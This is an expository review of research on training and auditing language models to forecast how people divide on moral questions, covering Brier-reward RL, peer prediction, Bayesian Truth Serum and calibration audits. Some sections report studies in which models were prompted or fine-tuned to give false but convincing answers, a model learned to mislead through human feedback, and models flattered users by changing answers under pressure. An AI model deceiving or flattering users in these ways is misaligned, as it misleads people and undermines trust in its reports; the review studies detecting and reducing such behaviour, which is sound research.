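In one update on the messages question, the trainer draws a respondent, who answers "wrong". The model writes three replies, which predict that 50%, 60% and 90% of people will answer "wrong". (Li and colleagues used 32 replies per prompt.) Their Brier rewards are 0.75, 0.84 and 0.99, and the average is 0.86. The trainer makes the 90% reply more likely, because its reward is above average, and the other two less likely, which moves the model away from the true share of 60%. When another respondent answers "not wrong", the 90% reply gets 0.19, and the model moves back by more than it had moved away.

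| Forecast | Reward if "wrong" | Reward if "not wrong" | Average at 60/40 | Average standardised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | +0.07 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 | +0.23 |

The last column shows how a detail of the algorithm can spoil this. Li and colleagues used GRPO, which in its standard form also divides each reply's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. The rewards are more spread out when the respondent answers "not wrong", so the division shrinks the heavy penalty on the 90% forecast, and that forecast then scores higher than a forecast of the true share. A trainer can avoid this by leaving out the division.

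### Many single votes or fewer full distributions

Li and colleagues compared two ways of using 50,000 votes to train a model. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 pairs of replies with ten votes per pair, and taught the model to write the resulting vote share. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one vote per pair. The table gives each method's mean squared error on 1,000 new pairs, measured against the share from ten votes per pair.

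| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, no training | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised, 5,000 pairs | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Log reward, 50,000 pairs | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Brier reward, 50,000 pairs | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Training on many single votes with the Brier reward worked best. Li and colleagues suspect that the log reward's heavy penalties made training unstable. The comparison with supervised training changes both the method and the data, but they also ran reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes, and it did worse than on the 50,000 single votes. That supports their view that the variety of questions matters more than a precise vote share for each one. The supervised method was also handicapped because it learned to reproduce digits. If the right answer was 0.6, nothing in the loss itself made 0.7 a smaller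 mistake than 0.1.

The remaining errors are large. A mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points. With ten votes per pair, sampling error can account for at most 0.025 of the 0.076, so the typical error is still at least 23 points after removing it.

The votes also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rather than from people. It played characters such as a safety advocate, an arts critic and an everyday user. The experiment therefore shows that one model can learn the spread of another model's votes. Li and colleagues did test on about 1,000 comparisons with three human annotators each. The Gemma model trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but this shows only that it can pick the majority's choice. Their ECE figures also use majority labels, and by that measure temperature scaling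 was slightly better than the Brier reward on Gemma.

The training also made Qwen's verdicts depend less on the order of the two replies, a well-known bias. Before training, Qwen gave the same verdict only about 50% of the time when the replies were swapped. After training with the Brier reward, it did so 90% of the time.

### Stating the shares or answering in them

Li and colleagues train a model to state the share of people who give each answer. Fine-tuning on answer letters instead trains the model to choose each answer as often as people do. If the letter probabilities are 60% and 40%, a researcher who can see them has a forecast of how people would split, but a user sees only one answer.

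Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to answer in shares if the reward accounts for how likely the model was to give each answer. With a reward of 1 for matching a respondent and 0 otherwise, the model would learn to always answer "wrong" on the messages question, because "wrong" would earn 0.6 on average and "not wrong" 0.4. *SanSi* (2026) describes a correction that subtracts the probability the model gave to its own answer from this reward. A model that answers "wrong" 90% of the time then earns an average of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for "wrong" and 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 for "not wrong". It shifts towards "not wrong" until both averages reach zero at 60/40. On average, these updates follow the gradient of half the Brier score.

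*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) scores a batch of answers as one distribution, then credits each answer by how much it changes the score. The paper applies this method to numerical predictions, but it can also be applied to judgments. Suppose nine of ten replies to the messages question are "wrong". The squared error against the true 60% is 0.09. Removing the one "not wrong" reply would raise the error to 0.16, so the trainer rewards that reply. Removing any of the others would lower the error slightly, so the trainer discourages them.

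For the reasons already given, an assistant is better trained to state what share of people would give each answer, and a model simulating a survey is better trained to give each answer as often as people do. But matching the shares on each question doesn't make the simulated respondents realistic. Someone who objects to reading a partner's messages will probably also object to tracking the partner's phone, and a model that draws each answer separately will miss that connection. A model can't learn this connection from group totals for single questions, so the training data would have to include individuals' answers to several questions.

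### Flat predictions, stereotypes and memorised surveys

A model that can't tell which questions divide people gets its best expected score by predicting something close to the average distribution. This hedging is sensible, but it can be mistaken for knowledge of disagreement. The equal shares in the regression study are an extreme case. Cao and colleagues found a milder one, in which predictions varied less between countries than people's real answers did, both before and after training. An average error doesn't reveal this, so it helps to compare how much predicted and real shares vary across questions and groups.

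Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups, as when they underestimated how many Democrats would be unlikely to read a given book. Training on survey results replaces such estimates with measured shares for the groups in the data. But SubPOP describes each group by a single trait. It gives the shares for women and for Republicans, and a model has to estimate how Republican women answer. Huang and colleagues' second stage makes that estimate by assuming the effects of the two traits don't depend on each other. Even a correct share for Republican women is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks.

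Memorisation is harder to rule out. Pew publishes its results, so the model's pretraining data may include them even if the questions are held out of the fine-tuning data. Comparing the model with its version before fine-tuning doesn't rule out memorisation either. Fine-tuning might make it easier for the model to recall published figures, so separate tests are necessary.

### Moving to new moral questions

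There is little evidence that training on opinion surveys helps with questions like the one about reading a partner's messages. The survey studies mostly test questions about public affairs and broad social values. Cao and colleagues put 35 questions about religious and ethical values in their validation set, which researchers use to make choices during training, and report no final test on them. Jo's topics include religion and gender but not everyday conduct between individuals. Senthilkumar and colleagues did train on everyday conduct, but two of their three models did no better on the dilemmas than always predicting 50%.

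Newer models may do much better, but randomly splitting the questions into training and test sets would be a weak test of this. If the training set includes a question about reading a partner's email and the test set includes one about reading their messages, a model can do well by relying on the similarity. To test whether it has learned something more general, researchers would need to leave a whole area of conduct, such as privacy between partners, out of the training set and test the model on that area.

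## Training and testing models with peer prediction

The mechanisms that reward people for honesty need only a group of respondents and a way to compare their reports, so the respondents can also be language models. Researchers then don't have to survey anyone, and a computer can score answers to thousands of questions. Using models also avoids Lehmann's main objection to peer prediction, that an incentive can't influence people who don't understand it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the model understands its reward.

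The drawback is that the scores only compare models with one another. On the messages question, one model's answer might predict another's very well even though both are far from what people think.

### Scoring an answer by what it helps predict

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give two models the same question and use a third model, the predictor, to compare their answers. The predictor estimates how likely the second model's answer is, once without seeing the first model's answer and once after seeing it. The first model's score is the difference:

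score = ln(probability of the second answer, given the first) − ln(probability of the second answer alone)

If the first answer raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = ln 1.6 = 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 0.3, the score is ln 0.6 = −0.51. Each model takes both roles, and its total score is the sum of its scores over all the pairs.

The predictor reads a prompt containing three earlier questions with answers from two students, Alice and Bob, followed by a new question with only Alice's answer. The researchers then compute the probability that the predictor assigns to Bob's actual answer. Answers, including the reasoning, are usually 300–1,000 words long, so the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the conclusion.

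Qiu and colleagues expect informed answers to score well because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong. Someone who gets it wrong is less able to help predict what a better-informed person will write. Agreement alone isn't rewarded, because if the predictor already gave Bob's answer a high probability, seeing Alice's answer can't raise that probability much.

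### Recovering accuracy after deceptive training

Qiu and colleagues tested this on 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. The questions came from tests with answer keys, which the team used to measure accuracy but not in the scoring. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and one copy was instructed to give false but convincing answers. The predictor, SmolLM-135M, had about a sixtieth as many parameters.

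The team first fine-tuned Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the high-scoring answer in each pair over the low-scoring one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, they built pairs using a judge model's grades, from 1 to 10, for each answer. Training on those pairs recovered less accuracy, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, a model about 50 times the size of the predictor.

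Llama could already give the correct answers before the deceptive training, so the reward only had to restore them. Training with peer prediction had little effect on a Llama that had not been taught to deceive. The experiment is good evidence that peer prediction can undo deceptive training, but weak evidence that it can teach a model anything new.

### Weak predictors, strong judges and the cost

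Surprisingly, a weaker predictor often works better. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the predictor. The likely reason is that a strong predictor can solve the problem itself and gains little from Alice's answer. A weak one has to rely on her, so an honest answer greatly improves its predictions and a misleading one makes them much worse.

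Most of these deceptive models were prompted to deceive. A model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback showed a similar pattern.

Detecting deception is a different task from recognising correct answers. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlate with whether an answer was correct, for participating models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

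| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, wrong answers scored higher on average than correct ones, and the largest judge beat every version of peer prediction. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no variable tend to be low. This only partly explains the weak correlation between answers' scores and their correctness, because the maximum is still about 0.8 when scores are normally distributed and half the answers are correct. Average scores for whole domains tracked accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.50.

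That average hides large differences between subjects. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The humanities questions had answer keys, so questions without them, such as whether an act is wrong, are probably even harder.

Scoring the whole dataset with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor takes 20 to 80 hours on a single high-end chip. A judge of the same size takes 10 to 30 hours to grade one participant, so the time per participant is similar. Both methods cost far less than asking 100 people about each of 37,000 moral questions.

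### What the two theorems assume

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward.

The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as everyone's beliefs come from the same population of possible beliefs and don't differ too much. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and predictors. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the two ratios that the theorem limits are never more than about 2.7. To keep the gain from lying below 0.1 points with 95% probability, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many predictors. The training experiment had four participants and one predictor. The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, because the formula's numbers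 are sufficient but perhaps far larger than necessary. However, the theorem can't explain why such a small group worked.

Both theorems also cover only cases where one participant lies at a time. When Qiu and colleagues made two or three of four participants deceptive, with Mistral-7B as predictor, the deceptive answers scored higher than the honest ones. With a predictor of 360 million parameters, honest answers still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were. If most models learned the same prejudice from the same text, an unprejudiced model is in the same position as a single honest participant in a deceptive group, even if the other models aren't conspiring.

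### The truth serum inside one model

Mytsyk and colleagues need only one model. They sample 64 replies to the same question, each containing an answer and a prediction of how common the answers will be. Treating each reply as a separate respondent, they score it with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Training then makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Earlier researchers had applied related ideas without this kind of training. For example, Mytsyk and colleagues cite Goel (2023), who found that a model's "surprisingly likely" responses were more truthful on a test of common misconceptions.

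They aimed to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement in which the user gives an opinion, and asked each test question with and without the statement. Before training, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer on 23% of the test questions when the statement was present. After training, it did so on 4%, and its accuracy with the statement rose from 80% to 93%. Its accuracy without the statement fell by two points. The test set had only 100 questions, and the team ran each experiment once, so differences of a few points mean little.

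Suppose a user insists that reading a partner's messages is fine. Without pressure, the model would answer "wrong" in 80% of its replies. Under pressure, half of its replies just agree with the user and the other half are unaffected, so 60% are "not wrong" and 40% are "wrong". If the predicted share for "not wrong" is about 50%, that answer is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.50) = 0.18, so training rewards giving in. If the predicted shares are instead 65% for "not wrong" and 33% for "wrong", "not wrong" scores −0.08 and "wrong" scores 0.19, so training rewards answering "wrong" despite the pressure.

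Because the reward can't work until the predictions improve, Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise early in training, and it did in four of the five runs that used some version of the BTS reward. They also prove that, with accurate predictions and a large enough group, honest replies earn more on average than sycophantic ones. An honest reply here is one that matches what the model would say without pressure, and they note that their results don't address whether replies are correct.

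The method also can't correct a model that always gives the same answer and always predicts it. Every score is then zero, as it is for human respondents who do this, so training has nothing to reinforce. The reward is the same whether everyone in a group is honest or everyone reports the opposite of what they think, so training ends up at honest reporting only because it starts close to it.

### Which part of the reward does the work

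Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the reward removed and with other mechanisms. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured with an ordinary prompt that asks only for an answer.

| Reward | Change in answers flipped | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full BTS score | −19 | +13 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
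| Correct answers from a key | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust BTS | +11 | −13 |
| Robust BTS, fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

Rewarding the full BTS score worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but didn't require knowing them. Rewarding only the information score failed, as the theory predicts, because nothing rewarded accurate predictions. Rewarding only the predictions worked surprisingly well, even though that score doesn't depend on the reply's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, but one of their suggestions is that the prompt's promise to reward unexpectedly common answers was enough to discourage agreement.

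Peer Truth Serum rewards a reply for matching another reply, without asking for predictions, and the reward is larger if that answer has been rare in the past. Robust BTS, the version for small groups, has a stronger guarantee of honesty but didn't reduce sycophancy in either form. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the larger reward for rarer answers explains the difference, because it gives honest replies an advantage over sycophantic ones in the same group. They also suggest that noise could explain it, since Robust BTS compares each reply with only two others, which makes its scores much noisier than those based on all 64.

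The effect was weaker in other models. On the true-or-false questions with the ordinary prompt, Phi-3 changed its answer less often after training, but Llama, Qwen and Gemma changed theirs slightly more often. The team also had to use the correct answers to choose by hand when to stop training Phi-3, because it had started giving the same answer whether or not the user's statement was present. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 on invented user opinions paired with correct answers reduced flips to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation. The BTS reward is therefore mainly of interest where nobody has correct answers.

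The prompt asks what percentage of *people* would answer "true", but the reward compares that figure with the model's own 64 replies, which would cause trouble on moral questions. Suppose a model answers "wrong" to the messages question in 95% of its replies, while 60% of people would say so. An accurate forecast of 60% gets a prediction score of −0.33, and a forecast of 95% gets the best possible score, zero. The reward would teach the model to report its own answers as public opinion. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked this substitution of the model's replies for people's answers. The substitution matters less when the aim is only to stop a model from flattering users.

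### Models that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model automatically share the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, which suits the theory, but they also share the same mistakes. Using different models doesn't solve this, since companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of test results and 60% in another, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90%.

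*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) works out how much information a panel loses this way. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Some of the 51 may be due to bad labels, because the judges were deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, and people often disagree about that. The answers to forecasting questions are harder to dispute. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are worth about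 1.2 independent forecasters.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining models' answers makes them more accurate. The researchers took 25 answers per question from each of five models and combined them in five ways, including majority voting, weighting by confidence and choosing the surprisingly popular answer. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and on questions about events after the models' training, no method did better than chance. The models were still good at predicting how the votes would split, so rewarding a model for predicting other models' answers may not reward accuracy.

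The surprisingly popular answer was particularly unreliable. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, choosing the *opposite* answer was right 80% of the time, while on the other tests choosing the opposite did no better than chance. The 80% is partly due to selection, since the exam's creators kept questions that earlier models had got wrong. Nobody knows whether a set of moral questions also favors ones that models get wrong, so nobody could tell whether to choose the surprisingly popular answer or its opposite.

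Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models can therefore agree because of shared habits as well as shared knowledge.

Other studies have had more success with agreement. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), other models' agreement was the best way to pick one of 12 candidate solutions without seeing the correct answer. On one benchmark, this method reached 57% accuracy, compared with 37% for choosing the original model's most common solution. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that rules that also use the relationships between models' answers beat a simple majority on three datasets. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes its success to models making different mistakes. That is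 plausible in mathematics, where many wrong answers are possible. But on a yes-or-no moral question, all models that are wrong give the same answer, and a shared political or cultural leaning would push every model towards the same side.

Peer prediction is less exposed to this than voting, because it doesn't reward an answer for agreement that the predictor already expected. But it does reward a shared leaning that the predictor hasn't accounted for. If Alice's answer reveals that she is a social conservative, and Bob is one too, her answer helps predict his, whether or not conservatives are right about the question. A very weak predictor accounts for little of this, so the weakness that helps it catch liars may also make it reward shared prejudice.

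### Tests on moral and political questions

The closest tests use a related method, Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for labels that predict one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced the method. It starts with random "true" and "false" labels on a few claims, then adds and revises labels so that the model can easily predict each one from the rest and no two contradict each other. It finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, the method predicted their preferences no better than chance.

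Conventional morality does seem to be prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied the method to everyday moral judgments and, with each of four models, matched at least 81% of the human labels in one collection. In another collection, ETHICS, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on common-sense morality from 65% to 86%, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two experiences was more pleasant.

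These scores measure agreement with a single label for each question. ETHICS excludes ambiguous questions, for instance by requiring four of five annotators to agree. A question that splits the population 60/40 would pass that test by chance about 42% of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases its label would be the minority's answer. Alizadeh and colleagues' results therefore show that models can find the usual verdict on fairly easy cases without human labels, but not whether models can identify which cases divide people.

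*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports more worrying results for several label-free methods, which were tested on political statements, each labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy, and a researcher without an answer key would have had no way of noticing.

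Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to maths problems with claims about what governments ought to do. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the political claims middling scores. The maths accounted for less than 60% of the variance in every method's scores, where 50% would mean equal confidence about both. They admit that the mixture is artificial. Still, on the messages question, methods like these would probably give a confident verdict instead of showing that people are divided.

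Mytsyk and colleagues included some ethical material in a second experiment, which used five-turn conversations. In some, the model defended a position in a debate while the user kept objecting. In others, it answered questions built around a stereotype. Training made SmolLM3 hold out longer on average before changing its answer. But a debate answer counted as good if it matched the model's first answer, and "false" was always the right response to a stereotype, so a model that never changed its answers could get full marks on both without any knowledge of ethics or public opinion.

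### An experiment with withheld human judgments

None of these studies trains a model with peer prediction and then compares its forecasts with how people split on moral questions. A researcher could do this with fairly ordinary tools. She would write about 1,500 new questions on everyday conduct and set aside 500 for testing, including every question about privacy between partners. She would ask at least 100 randomly chosen members of a stated population to answer each test question, and would not publish their answers until the study ends.

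New questions are important because models already do well on old ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) asked models to predict the distribution of answers to questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The predicted and real distributions differed by only 0.011 to 0.023 in Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match. That leaves little room for improvement, and the models' training data may have included the published results.

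The researcher would then train copies of one model on the other 1,000 questions, with a different reward for each copy:

- Qiu and colleagues' score, using several model families as participants.
- The BTS score, with a prompt that asks about the other replies instead of about people.
- A reward for simply agreeing with the other replies.
- The BTS scores shuffled at random among the replies, to reveal any effect of the extra training itself.
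- A proper score on real human votes, to show how much improvement is possible.

Before and after training, each copy would predict what share of the population will give each answer. The researcher would compare these forecasts with the survey results using squared error, corrected for the number of respondents. Testing whether the model can guess individual people's answers would be a poor substitute, because prompt changes that improve those guesses can make the overall distribution less accurate, according to the full title of *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*.

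Five hundred test questions would probably be enough. If training reduced the typical error from 15 points to 13, the mean squared error would fall from 0.0225 to 0.0169. If that improvement had a standard deviation of 0.04 across questions, its standard error would be about 0.0018, so the difference of 0.0056 would be easy to detect.

The researcher should also report results separately for questions where people mostly agree and questions where they are split. A label-free reward could improve the average by making the model more confident on the easy questions, even if its forecasts get worse on questions like the one about messages. The near-zero correlation in the humanities and the overconfidence on political claims suggest this is more likely than a large improvement everywhere.

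If the BTS copy's forecasts became more accurate than the shuffled copy's, the reward would have brought out knowledge of public opinion that ordinary prompting misses. If its replies only became more consistent with one another, training would have strengthened an opinion the model already had.

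## Auditing a claim of calibration

Suppose a company says its model predicts the moral opinions of a country's adults to within 7 percentage points on average. An auditor can test this without knowing how the company trained the model, as long as she can survey those adults on questions the model hasn't seen.

### Settling the details in advance

The auditor should choose the population, the questions and the score before she collects any answers, because choosing them afterwards can make almost any model look good. She should also specify in her plan the model version, the prompts, the number of respondents and the rule for discarding answers.

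*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), a study of models' moral ratings in nine languages, shows how to keep such a record. The researchers dropped 79 empty replies out of 42,090, as their plan required, and reported the number. They also disclosed that they had sorted answers using the category "proportionality" where the plan said "liberty".

An audit also needs a rule for scoring refusals. If a model declines to answer 30 of 200 questions, and those 30 are the most controversial, leaving them out makes the model look better calibrated than it is. One remedy is to score each refusal as if the model had predicted equal shares for all answers.

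### Questions the model cannot have seen

New questions are the safest, since a model may have been trained on the results of any published survey. Russo and colleagues tried to disguise old ones instead. They took 22,451 posts from the Reddit advice forum and had GPT-4o-mini retell each one without the forum's jargon. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling came from there, and kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never identified as coming from the forum.

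This makes simple recall less likely, but a model that doesn't recognise a post may still have learned from thousands of similar ones. The commenters judged the original post, so if the retelling left out a detail that mattered to them, they and the model answered different questions.

### Baselines and a ceiling

The simplest baseline for judging an error of 7 points is a forecast that gives every answer an equal share. A tougher baseline is the average distribution. The auditor averages people's answers over a separate set of similar questions and uses the result as the forecast for every question.

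Human guessers are another baseline. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 555 Americans who rated how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview. GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings more accurately than any participant's own ratings did. GPT-5 was later more accurate than 97.8% of the participants.

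But the participants gave their own ratings rather than predicting the average, so anyone with an unusual opinion counted as a bad forecaster. Strimling and colleagues argue that judging what is appropriate already involves estimating a shared norm. That is plausible for chewing gum in church but less so for whether an act is wrong. It would be fairer to ask participants to predict what share of people would choose each answer, as Meister and colleagues did with their crowd workers.

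The auditor also needs a ceiling, such as the stand-in predictors that Baan and colleagues built from 20 of the 100 votes on each item. To see how much the overlap between the 20 votes and the 100 helped them, let p be the true share. The typical differences are:

20 votes against all 100: √(p(1 − p) × (1/20 − 1/100))

20 votes against the other 80: √(p(1 − p) × (1/20 + 1/80))

For a 60/40 question, these are 9.8 and 12.2 points. A better method is to split the respondents into two halves, use one half's shares as a forecast, and score both that forecast and the model's against the other half. A model that does as well as the half-sample is as informative as a poll of that size. A model could also do better than the half-sample, because the half-sample has its own sampling error.

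### An audit with a good average

Suppose the auditor asks 400 people each of 200 new questions. On 160 of them, 90% of people answer "wrong", and on the other 40, 58% do. The model predicts about 94% and 76%, overstating the majority on both kinds. In a separate set of questions with the same mix, the average share answering "wrong" was 84%. The table gives average errors in percentage points, ignoring sampling error except in the last row.

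| Forecast | 160 agreed questions | 40 divided questions | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 18 | 6.8 |
| Equal shares | 40 | 8 | 33.6 |
| Average distribution | 6 | 26 | 10.0 |
| Half of the respondents | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

The company's claim is true, since 6.8 is less than 7. The model does much better than a baseline that gives every answer an equal share, but most of that advantage comes from predicting that people will condemn the acts in these questions, as they usually do. The average distribution reflects that tendency without using any information about the particular question. On the divided questions, the model does worse than a 50/50 guess.

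To check that this isn't chance, the auditor can use a bootstrap. She draws 40 of the divided questions at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the average error, and does this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. If the errors on these questions have a standard deviation of 9 points, the interval runs from about 15 to 21, well above the 8 points for equal shares. If several questions are about the same kind of act, she should draw them as a block, because their errors will be similar.

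An auditor should use one half of the respondents to decide which questions are divided and the other half to score the forecasts. Otherwise some questions will count as divided only because the sampled respondents happened to split nearly evenly.

The average error can also be low when the model predicts one group badly. If the model is off by 5 points for the 90% of adults who live in towns and by 25 points for the 10% who don't, its population-weighted average error is 7 points. Only about 40 of the 400 respondents to each question would live outside towns, so the auditor may need to recruit more people from that group.

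### Rewording questions and reordering answers

A forecast that depends on trivial wording isn't reliable, even if it was accurate for the version the auditor used. She can repeat part of the test with each question worded several ways and the options reordered. If the forecast for the messages question ranges from 52% to 71% over five wordings, while people's answers range only from 58% to 62%, the model is reacting to differences in wording that barely affect people's answers.

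In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar test for models' confidence in factual answers. They measure how much a confidence score varies across prompts with the same meaning. They also check that the score changes when the meaning of the answer changes, because an estimator that always gave the same number would pass the first check. For moral questions, adding that the partner had confessed to an affair should change the forecast if it changes people's judgments.

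The auditor therefore also has to show the new versions to people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) did this with 20 scenarios, each in four versions. Each of the 132 participants saw one version of every scenario, so about 33 people saw each version. With that many people, a share near 60% has a standard error of 8.5 points, and only large effects of wording would be detectable.

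The results should show how much each forecast changed. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options in the World Values Survey, the models' country scores before and after shuffling correlated at 0.966 or higher. The models therefore did relatively well on the same countries both times, but the correlation would be just as high if every country's score had fallen by the same amount.

### Calibration within many overlapping groups

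Checking calibration in a few large groups can miss miscalibration in a smaller one, such as religious women under 30 in the countryside. *Multicalibration* requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group on a long list, and the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. A lender could assign everyone in a poor community the same predicted chance of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. These predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but would hurt the members who were likely to repay.

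To measure this in a survey, the auditor counts "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0. For each group and each predicted value v, she averages the following over all respondents:

(1 if in the group, otherwise 0) × (1 if the prediction was v, otherwise 0) × (v − answer)

For each group, the auditor adds up the absolute values of the averages across the predicted values. The multicalibration error is the largest of these totals.

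In the invented poll on the messages question, a model that predicts 60% for everyone has no error for the country as a whole, but it is 12 points too low for adults under 40 and 12 points too high for older adults. Each age group is half the population, so each has a weighted error of 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, which is the multicalibration error.

Because this measure weights groups by size, it can miss large errors in small groups. The measured error can be 0.05 even when forecasts are 50 points off for a tenth of the population, and that score puts no limit on the error for a twentieth. As with ECE, errors on different questions can also cancel, unless the list includes groups of questions, such as those about privacy.

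Multicalibration needs more data than ordinary calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), learning a calibrated predictor with error ε takes roughly 1/ε² samples, while learning a multicalibrated one takes roughly 1/ε³ if the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks. For an error of 0.05, that is 400 samples versus 8,000, and for 0.01 it is 10,000 versus a million. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the ratios are more meaningful than the totals. With a fixed list of k groups, the requirement returns to 1/ε², but the groups can divide the population into as many as 2^k cells (1,024 for ten overlapping groups), and each cell needs its own estimate.

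An auditor only has to check someone else's predictor. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that about (d + m)/ε² samples are enough to do this, where m is the number of different values the model predicts, d measures how rich the collection of groups is, and ε is the error. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% has 21 possible values, so with d = 10 and ε = 0.05 the formula gives about 12,400 answers, again ignoring constants. The answers have to be independent draws, so 12,400 answers from 62 people would not be enough.

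An auditor who can list the groups can calculate the total for each one. Ten yes-or-no traits give 4,520 groups defined by up to four traits, which a computer can check quickly. When there are too many groups to list, finding the worst one can be very hard, because the forecasts may be too high at some predicted values and too low at others. With 21 values, there are about two million such patterns. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can estimate the error accurately for every collection of groups. For some collections, training a multicalibrated predictor is easier than checking one.

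Testing a long list of groups also produces false alarms. If the model were perfectly calibrated and the auditor tested all 4,520 groups at the usual 5% level, about 226 would appear miscalibrated by chance. She can use half of her data to find suspicious groups and the other half to test those groups again.

### Where people disagree

Russo and colleagues' study of Reddit dilemmas is the clearest published example of a model that does well where people agree and badly where they don't. The study has 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. The researchers sorted the dilemmas into five groups of nearly equal size by the share of commenters who gave the more common verdict, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. They asked each model for a verdict as many times as there were human judgments. The best result came from a panel that mixed verdicts from ten models. Telling models to answer as Reddit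 users of a particular age and gender didn't help.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common human values. Russo and colleagues therefore devised a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each reply, it randomly draws a few values, according to how often commenters mention them when discussing that topic, and tells the model to judge the dilemma by those values.

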